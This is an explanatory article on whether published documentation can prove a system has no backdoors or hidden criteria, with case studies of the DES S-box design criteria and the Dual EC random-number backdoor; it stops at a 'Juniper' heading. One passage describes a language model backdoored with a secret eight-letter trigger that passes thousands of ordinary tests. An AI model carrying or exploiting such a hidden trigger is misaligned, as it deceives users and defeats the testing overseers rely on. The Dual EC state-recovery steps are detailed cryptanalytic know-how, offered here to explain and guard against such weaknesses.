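# Whether developer documentation can establish the absence of hidden criteria or backdoors in software and AI systems

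## What documents can show, and why absence is hard to prove

People who rely on software seldom see how it works inside, so they go by what its developer has published: a specification, an account of the design, sometimes the source code, and for artificial intelligence (AI) models a report on tests and risks. Readers use these documents to learn what the system does and to rule out things like a secret way in, an undisclosed rule, or a behaviour that appears only under conditions the developer has not mentioned. Documents serve the first purpose fairly well and the second badly. Cryptographers faced this problem long before AI developers did, when the design criteria of the Data Encryption Standard, a US government cipher, stayed unpublished for seventeen years.

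### Backdoors, hidden criteria and bugs

A backdoor is a concealed property of a system that gives someone who knows a secret, such as a password, a number or an odd phrase, access or an effect that other users do not expect. The input or circumstance that activates the hidden behaviour is called the trigger. Hidden criteria are a broader category that includes any undisclosed rule or condition that shapes a system's design or output. They need not be malicious or have a trigger. For example, a shop's search engine applies a hidden criterion to every query if it ranks the shop's own brands slightly higher without telling users. A bug is an unintended fault.

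Official definitions of a backdoor differ. The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. Under that definition, a manufacturer could document a backdoor and it would no longer count as one, even if it still gave access. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces two other definitions, one based on concealment and the other, from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2020, based on intention. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) requires intent, consent and access to be tested together, and notes that the computing community has never reached wide consensus on the term. For hidden criteria in software, the nearest published category is "hidden functionality", listed as *CWE-912* in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. It includes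 malicious code, games that programmers leave in as jokes, and built-in accounts that reduce maintenance costs.

Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* gives the most exact treatment, breaking every backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. In one of its cases, a D-Link router, the input source is the network connection. The trigger is a particular string in the field where a web browser identifies itself (read backwards, the string contains "editby04882joelbackdoor"). The payload is a jump past the password check, and the privileged state is that of a logged-in user.

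Thomas and Francillon then compare four versions of the same system: the one the developer has in mind, the one that exists, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the product apart. An intentional backdoor is present in the developer's version and the real system but missing from the user's version. An accidental vulnerability is present only in the real system. The two therefore differ in the developer's version, which outsiders cannot inspect. For example, a login routine might copy whatever the visitor types into a space of eighty characters without checking the length, so that an overlong entry spills into neighbouring memory and lets the visitor take control. This is a bug if the programmer forgot the check and a backdoor if the programmer left it out on purpose, but the code is identical in both cases. Thomas and Francillon call deliberate flaws of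 this kind deniable backdoors and hold that no technical examination can tell them from accidents.

A project's change history can sometimes show who inserted a line and when, as it did after a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003. But Thomas and Francillon concede that arguments of this kind rest on human judgement and do not prove intent. All eleven real-world backdoors in their table contained an explicit check, like the D-Link string, and none was deniable. However, the table covers only backdoors that were found, so it can't show that deniable ones are rare. Their one deniable case was a demonstration that researchers built into the web server Nginx.

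Hidden criteria raise the same problem. If a language model refuses to discuss a particular politician, a user cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the developer gave it an undisclosed instruction or its training data unintentionally produced the behavior.

### The documents and the three questions

Five kinds of document recur in the cases that follow.

- A specification sets out what a system should do, ideally in enough detail for a tester to check the system against it.
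- A design rationale is the developer's published account of why the system has the form it has.
- Source code is the program as programmers write it. It is the fullest description of a program's behaviour that a developer can give, though the computer normally runs a translated version, and what happens can also depend on the machine's clock, its settings and the other software on it.
- A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.
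- A published prompt is the text of the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of users' conversations with a language model.

A reader can ask whether any such document is true, whether it is complete, and whether it describes the system that actually runs. An example in the MITRE catalogue illustrates the differences. The manual for a wireless access point said that a web page was the only way to configure the device, but an undisclosed telnet server, a program that accepts typed commands over the network, was also running by default. The manual was therefore untrue. Without the word "only", it could have been true but incomplete. If the maker had instead added the telnet server in a later update, the manual would have been a true and complete description of the device only as it was before the update.

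A reader can check whether a document is true one statement at a time. Checking whether it is complete requires searching the system for anything the document leaves out. To show that it describes the running system, someone has to link the document to a particular copy of that system. That may be feasible for a program on the buyer's own computer, but it is much harder for a model on the developer's servers, where the user sees only the replies.

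Honest documentation can still omit a backdoor. Thomas and Francillon note that some manufacturers ship devices without knowing that the third-party software in them contains one.

### Presence and absence

One admission by the developer, or one example that others can reproduce, is enough to establish that a hidden criterion exists, though an example may not reveal the motive, as with the unchecked login. No comparably small piece of evidence can establish that there is none. Suppose a developer lists ten criteria behind a design and outside experts confirm that all ten were in use. Those confirmations would still be correct if there were an eleventh. The developer can add that there were no others, but that statement, like the list, rests on the developer's word. It still has some value, because people can hold the developer to it if an eleventh is ever discovered.

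*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that observers can find a system insecure by watching it fail, but can never observe that it is secure. Calling a system secure is a claim about an open-ended future, and a system with no known flaw may have one that nobody has found yet. Herley used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes the claim that it is unsafe.

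He considers two ways around this problem. One is to replace security with a list of goals that testers can check. A specification is such a list, and testers can establish that a system conforms to it. But the system can meet every goal and still fail if an attacker uses a method the list doesn't cover. The other is formal proof, which depends on its assumptions. Cryptographers can prove that Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over an open line, is secure if a certain computation is infeasible. If someone finds a fast way to do that computation, the exchange is no longer secure, even though the proof remains valid.

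The asymmetry also works against the accuser. No number of clean reviews can refute the claim that a system contains a hidden criterion somewhere. Herley directs his paper largely at claims of this kind, because people can always find a new reason to demand more precautions, and no observation would show the demand to be unwarranted. A developer's failure to prove that a system has no hidden criteria is therefore not evidence that it has them, since honest developers can't prove this either. A charge against a particular system needs its own evidence, such as a contradiction between the published account and the product, or an example of the behaviour.

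Documents are stronger evidence that nothing is hidden when a reader can rebuild part of the system from them. If a published procedure yields every number in a table, then no undisclosed rule picked those numbers one at a time, although an undisclosed preference may still have guided the choice of procedure. Narrow claims are also easier to establish than broad ones. For example, observation can settle whether a particular version gave correct answers to particular inputs last week.

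### What a clean run of tests shows

Testing gives such narrow claims a number. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

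Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this rule to surgeons, crediting the statistician Hanley, and recommended it for n above 30. (At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.) They did so because some surgeons took published series of keyhole operations with no catastrophic blood vessel injuries as a sign that the technique was safe. When Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to those series, the upper limit on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the study.

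The same arithmetic applies to software. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be less than one in twenty. This limit holds only if the trials are independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question are equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. It also holds only for the conditions tested.

Now suppose the system is a language model with a backdoor that opens when a request contains one particular string of eight letters, and the 3,000 trials are ordinary requests without the string. All of them pass. The 0.1% limit is correct for ordinary requests, because the backdoor never opens on them. But someone who knows the string will include it every time, and for that person the failure rate may be 100%. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, strings of eight letters, so if testers tried 3,000 random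 guesses, they would have roughly one chance in 70 million of including the right one. A trigger can also lie outside the input. Thomas and Francillon mention backdoors that read the system clock, and tests run in June can't detect a trigger set for December, however many requests the testers try.

The rule works for surgeons because next year's patients will mostly resemble last year's. But someone who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit by chance. More tests of the same kind lower the upper limit on the rate of ordinary failures, but they don't help rule out a planted one.

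Testers with access to the code don't have to rely on chance. MITRE recommends running the tests, recording which parts of the program ran, and then closely inspecting the parts that didn't. A check for a secret string often guards code that never runs in ordinary use, so this procedure helps testers find it. The procedure is much less effective against the unchecked login described above, because every login attempt in the tests runs the faulty line and the harm comes from an entry nobody tried. It also has little to find in a neural network, whose behaviours don't have separate lines of code.

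### Proof and inspection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, he allowed in the same essay that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the set of inputs is finite. This is practical for a function that takes a single byte, which has only 256 possible values. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, more than any computer could ever test. The method also assumes that nothing except the input affects the result.

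Where testers cannot try everything, they may be able to reason about the program instead. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs' behaviour has a given property and others' lacks it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, still leaves open a proof about a particular program, which engineers can make easier by writing the program in a restricted form from the start.

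Three other approaches do not rely solely on the developer's word. An audit is an examination by someone other than the developers, with access that the developer grants or the law requires. Reverse engineering means working out how a system functions from the finished product, though cryptographers have formally defined a sense in which some machine-learning backdoors are "undetectable", which limits what any such search can achieve. Cryptographic methods let a developer prove a stated fact, such as that a particular program produced a particular output, to someone who does not trust the developer and may not be allowed to see the program. Such a proof can tie a document to the system that runs, but even someone who is certain which program ran may not know everything it does.

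## The Data Encryption Standard: design criteria published after seventeen years

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher the US government adopted in January 1977 to protect its unclassified data. The government published every step of the cipher and every number in its tables, so anyone could build a working copy, but it withheld the reasons for choosing those numbers. The specification accurately and completely described how the cipher in use worked, but outsiders still could not tell whether someone had chosen the tables to make DES easy to break.

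### IBM's cipher and the NSA's advice

*The Data Encryption Standard*, by Smid and Branstad, gives an insider account from the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST. The NBS publicly requested candidate ciphers in May 1973 and again in August 1974. IBM responded to the second request with a cipher from its own research programme, and the NBS asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to evaluate it. The NBS had few alternatives, since it knew of fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) later noted that some NSA technical staff had moved to the NBS in the early 1970s to work in its computer security programme. In March 1975 the NBS published the whole algorithm in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

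DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and repeats one operation, called a round, sixteen times. Each round has four steps:

1. Stretch one half from 32 bits to 48 by copying some of its bits.
2. Combine the result with 48 bits of the key by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ.
3. Feed the 48 bits, six at a time, into eight S-boxes, each of which returns four bits.
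4. Rearrange the 32 resulting bits in a fixed order, called the permutation P, and XOR them into the other half. The halves then swap places.

An S-box is a fixed table with four rows and sixteen columns. The two outer bits of the six-bit input select the row, and the four middle bits select the column. The first row of the first S-box begins with 14, 4, 13, 1, 2, 15 and 11. For the input 000000, the outer bits select the first row and the middle bits select the first column, so the output is 14, or 1110 in binary. For 000010, the outer bits are the same but the middle bits are 0001, which select the second column, so the output is 4, or 0100.

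Every step in DES other than the S-boxes only moves, copies or XORs bits. If the S-boxes did no more than that, an attacker could write the cipher as a set of linear equations and solve for the key. The security of DES therefore depends heavily on the 512 numbers in the S-boxes, which came with no explanation.

### Why people suspected a trapdoor

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records a discussion among critics, designers and prospective users whom the NBS invited to a workshop in September 1976. A mathematician from Bell Labs remarked that the S-boxes looked constructed rather than random. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's development team, agreed. He said IBM had selected tables by criteria that made the cipher stronger, then chosen the ones that needed the smallest circuits from the large set that passed. Some of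 the criteria had turned out to match classified ones, and the NSA had asked IBM not to reveal them.

The critics feared that whoever chose the tables could break the cipher while nobody else could. Cryptographers usually call this kind of backdoor a trapdoor. John Scantlin, whose company Lexar was considering DES to protect large money transfers, said that his staff understood how the algorithm worked "but not why it works", and that their own analysis was making them more uneasy. Martin Hellman of Stanford University said that the NSA had an interest in imposing a weak algorithm. The workshop's chairman, Julian Bigelow, thought the design principles irrelevant because the algorithm itself was fully specified. That was a good answer for an engineer building a DES chip, but it did not help anyone judge how secure the chip would be. IBM's representatives said that they had designed no trapdoor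 into the cipher and found no accidental one in 17 man-years of analysis.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then investigated the affair. Its staff interviewed people at the NSA, the NBS and IBM, among others, and analysed more than 200 pages of documents. The full study was classified, but the committee published its conclusions in *Unclassified Summary* (1978). The committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had "indirectly assisted in the development of the S box structures", and had certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was free of any statistical or mathematical weakness. It also found that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way".

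The committee had access that no outside cryptographer had, so its finding is stronger evidence than a denial from the NSA alone. But readers of the summary had to trust the committee, which did not explain what "indirectly assisted" meant. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography*, reports that many people remained unconvinced because the government never released the details. *Data Encryption* (1978), published in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer eight months after the summary, predicted that many companies would take the view that they "surely would not use the DES".

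Later testimony did not settle who chose the numbers in the S-boxes. Tuchman had said at the workshop that the published algorithm was exactly what IBM submitted. In 2011 Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had helped to evaluate DES, told a conference, "We had to change the S-boxes". According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), he said that the agency had made them stronger, had changed nothing else and had put in no backdoor. The two accounts are compatible if the NSA made its changes before IBM's formal submission, but neither man dated the changes. George also said that the notes of the NSA's evaluation teams did not all agree. The agency's later role in Dual EC, a random-number standard with unexplained constants, may also be relevant to how far his assurance can be trusted.

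### How differential cryptanalysis works

The classified technique behind the criteria was differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, described the attack on DES they had been developing since 1988. The attack assumes the attacker can get messages of their choice, called chosen plaintexts, encrypted with the secret key.

An attacker who tries to follow one message through DES soon gets stuck, because unknown key bits alter the input to every S-box. So the attacker follows the difference between two messages instead. Suppose that the six bits arriving at an S-box are a for one message and b for the other, and that k stands for the six key bits. The S-box receives a ⊕ k and b ⊕ k. The difference between these is

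(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key has dropped out, and the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs without knowing either input.

The S-box then turns the input difference into an output difference, and some output differences are more likely than others. In the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. Only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur among these pairs, and 0010 occurs for eight of them, compared with two if the differences were spread evenly. One of those eight pairs is 000100 and 110000, for which the table gives 1101 and 1111.

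An attacker can use this unevenness to find key bits. If the attacker knows a and b and sees the output difference 0010, the S-box must have received one of the sixteen inputs that make up those eight pairs. Each input corresponds to one value of k, which leaves sixteen possible values for the six key bits instead of 64. Pairs with other differences give other lists of about sixteen values, and the correct value is on all of them.

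In the real cipher, the attacker sees only the input and the output after sixteen rounds. The attacker therefore predicts a chain of differences, round by round, and estimates its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. When a pair of ciphertexts shows the difference at the end of the chain, the attacker assumes the pair followed the chain and uses it to work out key bits. If the chain has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the attacker needs about a million pairs before one is likely to follow it.

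An S-box whose two inputs differ is called active. An inactive S-box receives identical inputs and always returns identical outputs, so it doesn't lower the probability of the attacker's chain. A designer can defend a cipher by making every possible chain pass through many active S-boxes, each with a low probability of producing the output difference the chain requires.

### The criteria that Coppersmith published

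Don Coppersmith worked on the S-boxes at IBM, where the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After outsiders had published the technique, Coppersmith (1994) listed eight criteria for the S-boxes and three for the permutation P in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

| Criterion | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Six bits in, four bits out | The largest size that let all of DES fit on one chip in 1974 |
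| S-2 | No single output bit close to an XOR of input bits | Keeps the cipher far from linear |
| S-3 | With the outer bits fixed, the sixteen middle values give sixteen different outputs | A difference in the middle bits alone cannot vanish |
| S-4 | Inputs that differ in one bit give outputs that differ in at least two | One active S-box forces at least two more in the neighbouring rounds |
| S-5 | The same for inputs that differ in exactly the two middle bits | As for S-4 |
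| S-6 | Inputs that differ in the first two bits and agree in the last two give different outputs | With S-3, stops differences from vanishing in two adjacent S-boxes at once |
| S-7 | For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs share an output difference | Each active S-box has a probability of at most 1/4 |
| S-8 | A stricter limit for three adjacent active S-boxes whose output differences all vanish | Weakens the attacker's best chain |
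| P-1 | Two output bits of each S-box go to middle inputs in the next round and two to end inputs | Each bit at an end input reaches two S-boxes |
| P-2 | The four output bits of an S-box reach six different S-boxes | Changed bits activate separate S-boxes |
| P-3 | If one S-box feeds a middle input of another, the other does not feed a middle input of the first | Rules out chains with exactly one active S-box per round |

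A few entries from the first S-box illustrate the criteria. Its first row contains each number from 0 to 15 exactly once, as S-3 requires. The inputs 000000 and 000010 differ in one bit, and their outputs, 1110 and 0100, differ in two, the minimum under S-4. The inputs 000000 and 001100 differ in the two middle bits, and their outputs, 1110 and 1011, differ in two bits, as S-5 requires.

Together, the criteria ensure that almost every chain averages at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round, or about 26 over sixteen rounds. If each active S-box has a probability of at most 1/4 and the S-boxes behave independently, the whole chain has a probability of at most about 4 in 10¹⁶.

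The exception is a chain with three adjacent active S-boxes in one round and none in the next, repeated every two rounds. It needs all three output differences to vanish. Under S-7 alone this could have had a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or one in 64. IBM added S-8 to push it lower, and in the finished tables the best such chain has a probability of

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about one in 234

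Biham and Shamir avoided having to predict the differences in some of the first and last rounds, so their chain has to hold for only twelve rounds, or six repetitions. Its probability is (35/8192)⁶, or about one in 2^47.2, so the attack needs about 2^47.2 chosen plaintexts, some 160 trillion. If each repetition had a probability of one in 64, the same calculation would give 2³⁶, about 2,400 times fewer.

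Trying every key takes up to 2⁵⁶ encryptions, about 450 times as many as Biham and Shamir's attack needs. Coppersmith calls the comparison misleading, because an attacker can try keys on their own computers, while the machine that holds the secret key has to encrypt the chosen plaintexts. The fastest DES chip in Schneier's list of commercial products handled 200 megabytes a second. It would have needed about 74 days to encrypt the attacker's text under one key, doing nothing else.

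Coppersmith also gave a reason for the secrecy. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had concluded that publishing the criteria would reveal differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many ciphers, and weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. By this account, DES did have hidden criteria, and their purpose was to protect its users.

### What a reader can check

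A reader with the 1994 paper and the published tables can test nearly every criterion on the list, because a short program can check all 512 entries. S-2 is less precise than the others because Coppersmith gives no numerical threshold for being too close to linear. For S-8, the reader can confirm the value of 35/8192 but not how hard IBM tried to get a lower one.

Such a program cannot test Coppersmith's statement that these were "the only cryptographically relevant criteria", because the criteria exclude some tables but do not determine which of the rest to use. Loebenberger and Nüsken count 2²⁵⁶ possible tables with six input bits and four output bits. S-3 leaves (16!)⁴ of them, about 2¹⁷⁷. The other criteria remove many more, but Tuchman spoke of a large set that passed, so IBM could have used a further, secret requirement to choose among them. IBM did apply one further rule, the preference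 for small circuits, which is known because Tuchman mentioned it.

The tables also contain regularities that the list does not require. Lexar's analysts reported that the fourth S-box was 75% redundant. In comments that Branstad and colleagues printed, the NSA called this an "interesting structure" with no known security weakness. It suggested that some of the patterns Lexar found might come from the layout of the chip or from quirks in a computer program.

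Outsiders had recovered part of the list long before 1994. Coppersmith credits a 1976 report by Hellman and others with finding several criteria by reverse engineering. Lexar found that at least two output bits always changed when one input bit changed or when two inputs differed by 001100. In June 1977 the NSA confirmed that both properties, S-4 and S-5 on the list, were design criteria.

Biham and Shamir's experiments, which Schneier quotes, support IBM's account better than any statement from IBM. They found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break. With the eight original S-boxes in a different order, it could be broken in about 2³⁸ steps, and changing even one entry in one S-box could weaken it. One would expect these results if someone had tuned the S-boxes against differential cryptanalysis, and other researchers can repeat the work. Such tests can also produce evidence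 against the designers, as they did for the S-box in two Russian algorithms, Streebog and Kuznyechik. The experiments also show that some of the critics misread the evidence in 1976, when they took the structure in the S-boxes as a warning sign. Some asked for random S-boxes, which would have made DES much weaker.

### Later attacks and the short key

While Coppersmith's paper was in preparation, Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which looks for XORs of input and output bits that agree much more or much less than half the time. It needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't need to choose the text. S-2 gave DES some protection against this attack, but it covers only one output bit at a time. Coppersmith wrote that a criterion covering combinations of output bits would have been better and that, as far as he could recall, IBM had not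 used one.

Anyone can find the gap in the published tables. In the fifth S-box, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, where an unbiased table would give 32. An attacker who guesses that the two differ is right 81% of the time. The table had been public since 1975, but outsiders had no reason to make this count until they knew of linear cryptanalysis, the attack that uses it. Coppersmith judged that this attack was still harder in practice than trying every key.

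DES eventually became too insecure to use because an attacker could try every key, and this weakness was never hidden. NIST's text of the standard specifies that 56 bits of the key are used. In October 1975, before the government had adopted DES, Hellman wrote to the NBS that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could search all the keys. At that rate the search takes about 20 hours. Participants in the NBS workshops disputed the machine's cost and how soon anyone could build it, but they already knew the key length.

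Cryptographers outside IBM and the NSA tried many other approaches. Manferdelli, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, helped search DES for "linear factors", a kind of internal regularity that could at best have let a personal computer break the cipher. The search showed that DES has none. Kaliski, Rivest and Sherman (1985), in *Is DES a Pure Cipher?*, built special hardware to test for certain algebraic weaknesses. In 1988, Smid and Branstad wrote that nobody had demonstrated a fundamental weakness in the algorithm.

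This record is better evidence about DES than the published rationale because it does not depend on the designers' honesty or memory, and it includes attacks, such as Matsui's, that the rationale did not cover. Anyone who had planted a weakness would have had to hide it from all these people, who had the complete tables. But the record needs to be long. From 1975 until about 1990, outsiders attacked DES without success while IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful unpublished technique. If the S-boxes had been weak against that technique, the public record for those fifteen years could have looked the same.

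## Dual EC: a random-number standard with unexplained constants

Decades of analysis found no backdoor in the tables of DES. Dual EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in June 2006, also contained unexplained constants, but outsiders worked out how these could serve as a backdoor. They built working copies of the backdoor using their own constants. They could not show that anyone held the secret number needed to exploit the standard version.

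### What the generator does

Encryption software constantly needs numbers that nobody else can guess. A computer collects a little physical randomness, such as the timing of keystrokes, and a fixed algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into a long stream of numbers. Some of these become secret keys. Others, called nonces, are used once and sent over the network unencrypted. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) write in *Dual EC* that the most important design goal is that nobody can predict any output from the others. If an eavesdropper could calculate the next key from a nonce, they could read whatever that key encrypts.

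Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime p. Two points on the curve can be added to get a third, and kP means the sum of k copies of a point P. A computer can compute kP quickly even when k is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from P and kP. Recovering k is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and all elliptic-curve cryptography depends on its difficulty.

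The standard fixes a curve and two points on it, P and Q. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, set out the algorithm in a short talk in August 2007. In the notation of Shumow and Ferguson's *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, sᵢ is the generator's secret state and φ takes the x-coordinate of a point. Each round computes three numbers:

rᵢ = φ(sᵢP)

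tᵢ = φ(rᵢQ)

sᵢ₊₁ = φ(rᵢP)

The generator drops the top 16 bits of tᵢ, outputs the rest and repeats the process from the new state sᵢ₊₁. On the P-256 curve, tᵢ has 256 bits, so each output block has 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

### Recovering the state from one block

The number of points on the curve is prime, so some number e satisfies P = eQ. Anyone who sees only P and Q would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find e. But someone who picked a secret number d and set Q = dP can calculate e at once. On a toy curve with seven points, where 7P is zero, let d be 3. Then Q = 3P and 5Q = 15P = P, so e is 5.

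An attacker who knows e and sees one output block can proceed as follows:

1. Put each of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits in front of the block. One of the resulting numbers is the full tᵢ.
2. For each number x, compute x³ + ax + b and look for a square root y. About half have none and drop out. The others give roughly 32,768 points A = (x, y).
3. Multiply each A by e and take the x-coordinate, φ(eA).

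One of the points A is the real rᵢQ. (The attacker may have picked the wrong one of the two square roots, but both lead to the same x-coordinate in the end.) For this point,

eA = e(rᵢQ) = rᵢ(eQ) = rᵢP

and the x-coordinate of rᵢP is sᵢ₊₁, the next state. To find out which candidate is the right one, the attacker runs the generator forward from each and compares the result with the next bytes of real output. Shumow and Ferguson tried this with a Q they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state, and from there an attacker can compute every later number, including the keys.

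Real software gives the attacker less output. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, often reveals only 28 consecutive bytes, which leaves 32 bits to guess instead of 16. Bernstein and his co-authors helped to test the attack on four TLS libraries. They replaced the standard constants with their own because they did not know e for the originals. They report that, on a small research cluster, the attack took at most about two seconds against one library from RSA Security, an hour against another and three hours against Microsoft's.

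### What NIST's text included and left out

NIST's SP 800-90 specified the algorithm completely. P was the curve's usual starting point. Q was a long number, and the document did not state how it was derived. It also did not mention that the NSA had supplied Dual EC, or explain what someone who had generated the points might be able to do. Its listed authors, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, both worked at NIST.

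Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so it needed a justification. At a NIST workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson of Entrust said that it offered "increased assurance". Kelsey drafted a similar rationale for a parallel American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard. He wrote that a very conservative designer might choose Dual EC because its security rested cleanly on one hard problem. In a bracketed note to his colleagues he added, "I'm really blowing smoke here", and asked someone who understood the attacks to check the passage. The rationale was reasonable for attackers who had to solve the discrete logarithm problem, but it did not cover attackers who already knew the solution.

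In an appendix, NIST did describe how users could generate new points verifiably at random. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, part of a website by Bernstein, Lange and other cryptographers, quotes the passages that undercut this option. NIST advised users to keep the listed points "to avoid using potentially weak points". It also required the listed points in any product needing certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic products, so a manufacturer that replaced Q as a precaution could not have its Dual EC certified.

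In October 2004, long before publication, Kelsey asked Johnson by email where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key", which corresponds to choosing d and publishing Q = dP. He added that one could also generate Q in a standard, open way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The exchange became public in 2014.

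### From the patent to the withdrawal

The first known written description of the backdoor is a provisional patent application that the Canadian company Certicom filed on 21 January 2005, naming Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone as inventors. Brown and Vanstone wrote that people who standardise or implement the generator might know a number that lets them predict all its future output. They described how law enforcement agents could use this to read encrypted traffic, an arrangement called key escrow. They also explained how to prevent the backdoor by deriving Q from a hash.

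*Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow*, from Project Bullrun, reports that the patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense for a decision on secrecy. On 2 February 2006 an NSA reviewer recommended against a secrecy order. The World Intellectual Property Organization published the application in full on 27 July 2006, a month after NIST issued the standard. Few cryptographers read patent filings, so the application drew wide attention only in December 2013. Brown later said he had tried to make the possibility known quietly and had expected NIST to drop the default points once others publicised it.

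In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual EC's output was also measurably biased, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his method of detecting the bias. NIST did not make the obvious repair, which was to output far fewer bits per round. That would also have closed the backdoor, since an attacker missing 128 bits instead of 16 would have had 2¹²⁸ candidates to try.

In March 2007 NIST changed the algorithm in a way that made the backdoor easier to use. Under the 2006 text, software could XOR additional input, such as the time, into rᵢ before the next multiplication by P. Someone with e can compute rᵢP but not rᵢ, so they could not compute the result of this step. Under the 2007 text, the generator computes sᵢ₊₁ = φ(rᵢP) after the output and only then mixes in the additional input. Someone with e can compute sᵢ₊₁ and, if they can guess the input, the result of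 mixing it in.

NIST's stated reason for the change was "backtracking resistance", which means that someone who steals the generator's current state should not be able to work out earlier output. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* shows that reversing the order of two steps would have achieved this with less computation. Project Bullrun suspects that the NSA asked for the change after noticing that additional input broke the backdoor, but says the intent is unclear. The published reason was real, but readers could not tell from it whether there was another.

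Shumow and Ferguson gave their talk five months later. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had d or e. They suggested dropping more bits, or generating a random Q for each copy of the generator. After Bruce Schneier warned readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances, NIST wrote to him in November 2007 that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and that it was not withdrawing the algorithm.

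Most cryptographers then considered Dual EC defunct. On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times*, *ProPublica* and *The Guardian* published reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that the two Microsoft researchers found. Dozens of commercial products turned out to offer Dual EC, and it was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in the deal that made Dual EC the default.

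NIST reopened the standard for comment in September 2013 and announced in April 2014 that it would remove the algorithm. Edward Felten of Princeton University, who served on a panel of outside experts that examined what had gone wrong, wrote that NIST should not have let the NSA supply P and Q, or should at least have asked for evidence that they were random. Donna Dodson, NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, told Physics World (*Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*) that NIST had asked whether the algorithm had a backdoor, when it should have asked whether it *could* have had one. NIST could have answered the second question from the equations alone.

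### What is proved and what is inferred

The mathematics proves that e exists, that whoever generated Q could easily have known it, and that anyone who knows it can break real products. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows e. The agency supplied the points and, according to Kelsey, said it had generated them "in a secure, classified way".

Richard George, the former NSA official who had vouched for the agency's changes to the S-boxes, denied that there was a backdoor. He told Physics World that the values were randomly generated and that the agency does not know how they are related. He also said he had been told which system generated them, so part of his assurance is second-hand.

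The randomness of the values does little to help his case. If d is random, then Q = dP is also random, and it passes every statistical test that an innocently chosen point would pass. The risk depends on whether anyone kept d. The NSA cannot prove that it deleted such a number, although it could prove that it had e by publishing it.

The circumstantial evidence is nevertheless strong. If the NSA had thrown d away, it would have lost nothing by letting Johnson discuss an openly generated Q, and it would have had little reason to pay a company to make such a slow generator its default. Most cryptographers therefore infer that the NSA kept d, but this has not been proven. In 2014 Dodson said that NIST still did not know whether there was a deliberate weakness.

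### Juniper: a replaced constant

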